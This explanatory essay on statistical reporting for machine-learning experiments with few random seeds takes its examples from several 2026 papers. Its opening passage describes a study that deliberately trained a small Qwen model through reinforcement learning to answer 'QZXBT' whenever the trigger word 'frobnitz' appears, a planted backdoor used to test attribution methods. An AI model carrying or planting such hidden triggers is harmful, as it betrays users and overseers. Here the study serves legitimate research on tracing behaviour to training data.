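A count of significant runs is particularly misleading when two methods get the same count on different seeds. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests methods that trace a model's behaviour back to the training episodes that produced it. So that the right answer would be known, Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model to reply "QZXBT" when the prompt contained the nonsense word "frobnitz", using reinforcement learning that rewarded some of the responses that did so.

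The study gives each response two scores. The direction score measures whether the response would push the model's weights towards producing "QZXBT". The size score, which serves as a control, measures how strongly the response would change the weights in any direction. Each result is the probability that a response with the planted behaviour ranks above one without it, after correcting for fluency, where 0.5 is chance.

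| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | 95% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.580 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Size | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) | 0.662 | 0.36 to 0.96 |

The intervals in brackets come from the paper and were computed by resampling responses within one run. Each score is above chance on two of three seeds, with the exception being seed 0 for direction and seed 1 for size. Reporting "2 of 3 significant" for each would make them look equally good and hide that their order changes from seed to seed. Cohen's d wouldn't help either, because both effects count as "large" (0.98 for direction and 1.35 for size, measured from 0.5) even though both intervals across seeds include chance.

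Nautiyal decided in advance that direction had to beat both chance and size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met this standard. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide. Nautiyal deserves credit for calling the result inconclusive instead of rounding the width down to 0.15.

Generating new responses from the same seed-1 model lowered the direction score from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. Nautiyal concludes that intervals from one set of responses understate the uncertainty. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because if the second interval was about as wide as the first, the difference of 0.098 has a standard error of about 0.055 and p is about 0.07. A borderline result, like seed 2 in the invented data, can easily lose its significance on new data. The difference between the size scores on seeds 0 and 1 is much harder to attribute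 to sampling (p < 0.001). The planted behaviour also varied, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

One finding held on all three seeds. When Nautiyal looked only at the "QZXBT" tokens instead of whole responses, their gradients pointed in the expected direction, with similarities of 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 on a scale from −1 to 1. The interval within each run is far above zero, but the interval across seeds extends from −0.01 to 0.44. Nautiyal claims only that the pattern repeats, not how large it is, which is about as much as three seeds can support.

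### When three seeds are enough

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also used three seeds, but their main effect is far larger than the variation between runs. They trained language models to state whether an answer depended on information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion. They tested whether it did by removing the suggestion and asking the question four more times. The metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on answers that depended on the information and on answers that did not, so guessing scores 0.50.

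For the model Qwen3-8B, the paper gives the result of every seed on several types of information. The last three types below did not appear in training:

| Type of information | Before training | Three seeds | Average gain | 95% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.86, 0.87, 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Data attached to the question | 0.51 | 0.75, 0.73, 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
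| Suggestion from a claimed expert | 0.68 | 0.79, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 |

Three seeds are plenty for the first row, where the average gain is about 19 seed SDs. The last row shows that, for these questions, the average effect on system-prompt notes is unlikely to be larger than 0.04 in either direction, which a count of "0 of 3 significant" could not have shown. The main text leads with the lowest-scoring of the three seeds (0.86), so the headline result is not a lucky run.

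The intervals in the table account for variation between seeds but not between questions. Zhou and colleagues resample questions and keep the trained model fixed, so their intervals account only for variation between questions. On FaithEval, a set of science questions with misleading passages, their intervals for the three seeds' gains are 0.03 to 0.18, 0.03 to 0.18 and 0.10 to 0.24. Two of these only just exclude zero, which readers could not have seen from "3 of 3 significant" alone.

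Using the midpoint of each interval as the estimate, the average gain is 0.127, with a standard error of 0.022 across seeds. Each interval also implies a standard error of about 0.037 from the choice of questions. Averaging over seeds may not reduce this error, because all three models answered the same questions. Even with no reduction, the combined standard error is at most √(0.022² + 0.037²) = 0.043, about a third of the gain. The improvement therefore probably holds for new seeds and new questions of the same kind.

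The seed also determines only the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. All three runs learned from examples generated by the same original model, and generating new examples for each run could increase the variation.

The smaller differences in the study are less certain. Training only on the final answer section, not the reasoning before it, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on users' suggestions, compared with 0.86 for the standard method, but the standard method's seeds ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. On a larger set of questions, the two seeds of the new variant were 0.031 and 0.024 better than the standard run. The first gain has an interval of 0.003 to 0.060, but that interval covers only the difference between two particular models. With a seed SD of about 0.021, two runs of the same method would typically differ by 0.021 × √2, or about 0.03. The paper's claim that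 the variant works "at least as well" is reasonable, but showing that it works better would take more seeds.

The other models in the study have one seed each. Qwen3-14B improved from 0.80 to 0.90, which would be almost five seed SDs if its results varied as little across seeds as the 8B model's. Assuming similar variation is reasonable, though an SD from three runs of a different model is weak support for it.

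### Seeds in one experiment, significance in another

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe the features of sparse autoencoders. Its main metric, generative accuracy, tests whether a description is specific enough to be useful. Another language model writes ten sentences from the description, and the score is the percentage that activate the feature strongly.

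The paper checks both kinds of sampling, but in separate experiments. One of them trains the describer with four seeds on layer 29 of the model Gemma 2 9B and scores each run on the same 100 features:

| Metric | Four seeds | Mean | SD | 95% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 41.8, 41.9, 40.7, 39.8 | 41.05 | 0.99 | 39.5 to 42.6 |
| Input score | 78, 79, 75, 78 | 77.5 | 1.73 | 74.7 to 80.3 |
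| Output score | 67, 70, 71, 68 | 69.0 | 1.83 | 66.1 to 71.9 |

The input score measures how well a description predicts which texts activate the feature, and the output score measures how well the description matches the feature's effect on the model's writing. These results support the claim that the method is stable in this setting. The seed also determined which features the describer learned from, so the SDs include variation from that choice as well as the usual training noise. But the experiment didn't include a competing method, so it can't show that the new one is better.

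The other experiment does compare against competitors, but it has only one trained describer. On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues resampled the test features and found that this describer's descriptions gave generative accuracy 5.9 points higher than GPT-5's (95% interval 2.2 to 9.7, p = 0.0014). This tests a single training run, with features as the sample.

A reader can combine the two experiments by assuming that the seed SD is the same for both models. The interval of 2.2 to 9.7 implies a standard error of 1.91 from the choice of features. Adding a seed SD of 0.99 raises the standard error to 2.15 and widens the interval to 1.7 to 10.1. But four runs are compatible with a true seed SD of up to 3.7, which would widen the interval to −2.3 to 14.1. The gain over the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, is 24.5 points and would be distinguishable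 from zero with either seed SD.

The choice of competitor matters more here than the seed. The significance test uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5, while the paper's main results for the same layer give 54.47. With a score of 54.47 and the same standard error, the gain would be 3.9 points and p would be about 0.04. Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions scored higher, at 55.67, but the significance tests omit them. The gain over Claude is 2.7 points, and if its standard error is also about 1.9, p is about 0.15.

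## How to report five or fewer runs

He and colleagues printed the score of every seed, so a reader can combine their two experiments. A paper that gives only a significance count and a d prevents this kind of check. On the invented data, such a paper might read:

> Method B gives significantly more faithful explanations than method A (significant in 4 of 5 runs, d = 1.2).

A better report is longer, but still only a paragraph:

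> We tested whether training with method B instead of method A raises comprehensiveness. We trained five pairs of models, one pair per seed, with the same initial weights and data order within each pair, and scored all ten models on the same 1,000 reviews. Every run finished, and we excluded none. Method A scored 0.412, 0.398, 0.405, 0.421 and 0.409, and method B scored 0.443, 0.410, 0.429, 0.417 and 0.426. On average, B scored 0.016 higher (95% t-interval over seeds −0.0005 to 0.0325; paired t-test, p = 0.054). We had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.01 would not matter. A loss of 0.01 or more is unlikely (one-sided p = 0.006), but we cannot tell from five seeds whether B is better, or better by enough to matter. The interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of reviews.

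### What each change adds

The weak version makes a claim about training methods but calls the result "significant" based on tests on reviews. Because the claim is about training methods, the better version uses the run as the unit of analysis, so n = 5.

Printing all ten scores takes less space than a bar chart and lets readers calculate any of the tests or effect sizes themselves. It also shows that method A did better on seed 4. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for new researchers, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends plotting individual runs whenever there are 20 or fewer, because averages hide outliers and crashed runs.

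The mean difference comes before the p-value because it is the result readers can use. Krishnamachari also suggests reporting a relative effect where it helps. It doesn't help much here. The gain of 0.016 is 4% of method A's average, but random words can also score above zero, so the gain is a larger share of A's advantage over random words.

For confidence intervals, the tutorial usually recommends a bootstrap, but it switches to the t-distribution below about eight runs. Its default significance tests need the same exception for small samples. For paired data, it recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs.

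The report also specifies what the paired models share, because using the same seed doesn't guarantee that they train under the same conditions. Suppose method B draws extra random numbers during training to choose which words to mask. If the data order comes from the same random-number generator, the two models will soon get the data in different orders. Krishnamachari describes this problem in simulations and recommends separate generators for the shared conditions and for each method's own random choices.

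Readers need to know how many runs the researcher trained, because dropping just one can double Cohen's d. The safest approach is to write down the exclusion rule before seeing any scores, then report how many runs it removed. If the exclusions change the result much, the paper should report the result with and without the excluded runs. It should also report any crashes, because crashing on one seed in five is a problem with the method.

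The final results should also come from seeds that weren't used for tuning. If a researcher tunes method B on the seeds in the final table, some of its advantage may come from settings that happened to suit those seeds. In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) developed a controller for simulated physical tasks on seeds 0 to 82, then reported results for all ten seeds from 83 to 92.

The better version leaves out both d and the count without losing anything. A researcher who wants d for comparison with other studies could write "paired d = 1.20 (mean difference divided by the SD of the five differences), Hedges' g = 0.96, 95% interval for the true d −0.02 to 2.36". The count could appear next to the scores as "B was significantly better on four seeds, and A was slightly better on one (p = 0.5)".

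Zhang and colleagues report win counts this way, beside paired differences and t-intervals. On one task, their controller beat its base version on 0 of 10 seeds, but all ten differences were exactly zero, so it did no worse either. It was designed to fall back on the base version when its predictions were unreliable. On a pole-balancing task scored out of 500, their controller beat a rival on 4 of 10 seeds. The mean difference was −12 points, with an interval from −102 to 78, so the results give little reason to prefer either controller.

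### A good report of three seeds

The pilot experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* is a good example of how to report an inconclusive result. It tested whether a language model learns more from prompts on which automated judges disagree. The researchers trained two versions of a small Qwen model, one on high-disagreement prompts and the other on randomly chosen prompts. They used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They repeated this with three seeds, then scored the models on 120 new prompts using a judge not used in training.

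The paper reports the three differences (0.035, 0.033 and 0.002), their mean of 0.023, the t-interval from −0.023 to 0.069 and the sign-flip p-value of 0.25. It also explains that a p-value of 0.13 reported earlier was one-sided. It concludes that the pilot shows neither an improvement nor equivalence, although all three differences are positive and "better in 3 of 3 runs" would have been accurate and much more impressive.

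An earlier analysis pooled the prompts from all three seeds and found p = 0.41. The paper now treats this result as secondary because the pooled test is pseudoreplication, meaning it counts prompts rather than training runs as independent samples. This is the right decision for a claim about how to choose training prompts.

Pooling usually makes p too small, but here it gave a larger p than the paired t-test on the three seeds (0.16). If the pooled test was two-sided, its standard error was about 0.028, compared with 0.011 across seeds, possibly because the difference varies a lot between prompts. Every model answered the same 120 prompts, so the variation between seeds may leave out much of that uncertainty. The t-interval is therefore more reliable for new seeds on these prompts than for new prompts.

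The pilot did not set a smallest effect of interest. According to the paper, a follow-up should set one in advance and use a power calculation to choose the number of seeds. If the true difference and SD equalled the observed ones, eight pairs would give 80% power. With three pairs, the true difference would have to be about 0.06 for the same power.

### The minimum detectable effect

That 0.06 is the pilot's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study has a good chance (usually 80%) of finding significant. For paired runs,

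minimum detectable effect = k × SD of the differences / √n

With many runs, k is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% power. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, use 2.9 with eight paired seeds. That is slightly too low, because the SD is itself an estimate. The noncentral t distribution gives these values:

| Pairs of runs | k | Minimum detectable effect in seed SDs | In the invented data (SD 0.0133) |
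|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.65 | 3.3 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 3.76 | 1.7 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.2 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.010 |

With five pairs, a multiplier of 2.9 would give 0.017 instead of 0.022, making the study look about a quarter more sensitive than it is.

Basavaraj and Kumar tested a change to the attention heads that combine information from different words in a small language model. They removed the part of each head's output that pointed in the same direction as the current word's own contribution. A control version removed the part along an arbitrary direction instead. The change lowered the model's prediction error by 0.0029 (p = 0.002), while the control raised it by 0.0011 (p = 0.20).

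The reported minimum detectable effect for the control is 0.0021, and using k = 3.27 raises it to 0.0024. A smaller effect could go undetected, so the control's p-value does not prove that the control does nothing. The t-interval for the control runs from −0.0007 to 0.0028, so a harm almost as large as the other version's benefit remains possible.

The minimum detectable effect is most useful before training starts. Afterwards, the interval is more informative because it also uses the observed mean. The minimum detectable effect is also not a cut-off for significance. In the invented data, an observed difference of 0.0165 would be significant, but a true difference of that size would often produce a smaller observed difference.

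The minimum detectable effect is also uncertain because it is calculated from an estimated SD. Across the 95% interval for the seed SD in the invented data, it ranges from 0.013 to 0.064.

To plan the number of pairs, Krishnamachari rearranges the large-sample formula to n ≈ 8 × (SD / difference)². For a difference of 0.01 in the invented data, this gives 14 pairs, close to the exact answer of 16. According to a figure caption in the tutorial, nearly 80 seeds are enough to reliably detect a d of 0.2, but the tutorial's formula gives 200.

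### Treating the seed as a random effect

A mixed-effects model analyses all 5,000 differences between methods at once without pretending that they are independent. For seed i and test example j,

difference = Δ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Δ is the average difference over all seeds and examples, uᵢ is seed i's deviation from that average, vⱼ is example j's deviation, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. The seed is a random effect, as people are in brain-imaging studies, so the model treats the five values of uᵢ as a sample from a distribution, usually a normal one.

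When every run scores the same number of examples, this model estimates Δ as the plain mean, 0.016. If the researcher leaves out vⱼ and uses four degrees of freedom, the interval matches the t-interval. Some software uses the normal distribution by default, which would give an interval of 0.004 to 0.028 and make the result significant. The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections avoid this, so a paper should name the one it used.

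Five seeds give only an imprecise estimate of how much the models themselves vary. If the sampling errors in different runs are independent, the estimated SD of uᵢ is 0.0119, with a 95% interval from about 0.005 to 0.038. We can also use the statistical model to estimate the true difference for each seed by pulling noisy results towards the mean. For seed 4, this changes the difference from −0.004 to almost exactly zero.

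The estimated variance between seeds can be zero even when the true variance isn't. If the true SD between seeds were 0.006, the same as the standard error within each run, the estimate would be zero in 26% of five-seed studies and 39% of three-seed studies. The model would then treat differences from the same run as independent, the mistake it was meant to prevent.

The best reason to use a mixed-effects model with five seeds is its example term, vⱼ. If sharing a test set gives the runs' sampling errors a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of Δ for new seeds and new reviews rises from 0.0059 to 0.0073. A t-test on five averages can't detect this shared error.

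The model is also useful when runs have different numbers of examples, or when several experiments can share one estimate of the seed SD. Otherwise, reducing each run to one number is simpler and gives the same answer, and Krishnamachari recommends starting with that method.

### Published rules and conference checklists

Some papers replace the significance test with a fixed multiple of the SD. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* requires a difference of more than twice the pooled SD. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) compare single runs of two explanation methods that pick out the most important part of a graph, such as a group of atoms in a molecule. They call a difference "resolved" if it exceeds 3 × √(SD₁² + SD₂²), where the two SDs come from repeated runs.

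These rules differ greatly in how often they would find a difference between two equally good methods. The following rates assume normally distributed scores, equal true SDs and no pairing:

| Rule | False alarms with 3 runs per method | False alarms with 5 runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| \|d\| of at least 0.2 | 82% | 76% |
| Difference in means above twice the pooled SD | 7% | 1.3% |
| Difference between single runs above three times the combined SD | 4% | 1.7% |
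| t-test with p < 0.05 | 5% | 5% |

The second rule becomes stricter as researchers add runs, so it can miss differences that a t-test would find. With five runs per method and a true d of 2, it detects the difference about 53% of the time, compared with 79% for the t-test. The droplet paper partly makes up for this by reporting how many pooled SDs apart two methods are. If a difference is below the threshold but has the same direction on every seed, the paper calls it a trend.

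The rule used by Verma and colleagues depends on uncertain SDs. They advise reading an SD from three seeds only as an order of magnitude. For one setting, their text describes three seeds and gives an SD of 0.003, but their table is labelled as five seeds and gives 0.015. Switching between these values could change the threshold several-fold. The seeds also control the search for explanations, not model training, so even a resolved difference applies only to the models they trained.

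Conference checklists leave most of these choices to authors. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, thinks this question is reasonable, because some training procedures give stable results and others vary wildly. He objects to the "statistics creep" that followed. By 2023, authors could also report "other information about the statistical significance" of the experiments to satisfy the question.

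That addition weakened the question for explanation scores. A p-value calculated from test examples is information about statistical significance, so reporting "4 of 5 runs significant" would arguably justify a "yes", even though it doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds.

Authors can also answer "no" if they justify it. NeurIPS (2022) accepts the amount of computation needed for error bars as a reason, and the *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the conference's form saved in 2026, has the same wording. For results from multiple experiments, the more specific *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) from NAACL, a language-processing conference, asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and for summary statistics such as the mean and variance. Those numbers are enough for an unpaired t-test, but a paired test also requires the individual scores or the SD of the differences.

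### When more seeds cost too much

Cost is a good reason to train only three models, but it doesn't make the results stronger evidence. Researchers can still get more evidence from a fixed budget in several ways.

Pairing runs is usually the way to detect smaller effects with the least extra compute, since sharing initial weights and data order adds no training. If the correlation between paired runs in the invented data were 0.8 instead of 0.25, the minimum detectable effect with five pairs would fall from 0.022 to 0.013. Reaching 0.013 with a correlation of 0.25 would take ten pairs. However, researchers can't choose the correlation, and methods with different architectures may have little to share.

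Comparing fewer methods also leaves more runs for each. With a budget of 15 runs, a team could train five methods three times each, or two methods seven times each with one run to spare. For a paired comparison of two methods, going from three to seven pairs lowers the minimum detectable effect from 3.3 to 1.3 seed SDs.

Smaller models make many more runs affordable. Basavaraj and Kumar trained 24 models of about 51 million parameters for $15.58, or roughly 65 cents each, though they say their results may not hold for larger models. A team could use a small model to test whether a training method has a consistent effect, then train a few large ones to check whether the effect is about the same size. The small model's seed SD shouldn't simply be used as the large model's when that is missing, because results may vary across seeds by different amounts at the two sizes.

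Reducing evaluation noise is worthwhile when scoring is noisy and training is expensive, though it would achieve little in the invented data.

If none of this is possible, the paper should make a narrower claim, such as "This model's explanations score higher than that model's on reviews like these." That claim needs no additional seeds, and it may be all a company wants to know when choosing between two finished models. The paper can still report a claim about training methods as a pilot result, with its interval and an estimate of how many seeds a full study would need.

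Adding seeds only after a disappointing result raises the false-positive rate. After getting p = 0.054, the researcher in the invented experiment might train five more pairs and test all ten together. If the methods were equally good, testing at five pairs and again at ten would raise the rate from 5% to between 8% and 9%. The researcher can avoid this by planning both tests in advance with stricter thresholds, or by treating the first five pairs as a pilot and testing only the new ones.
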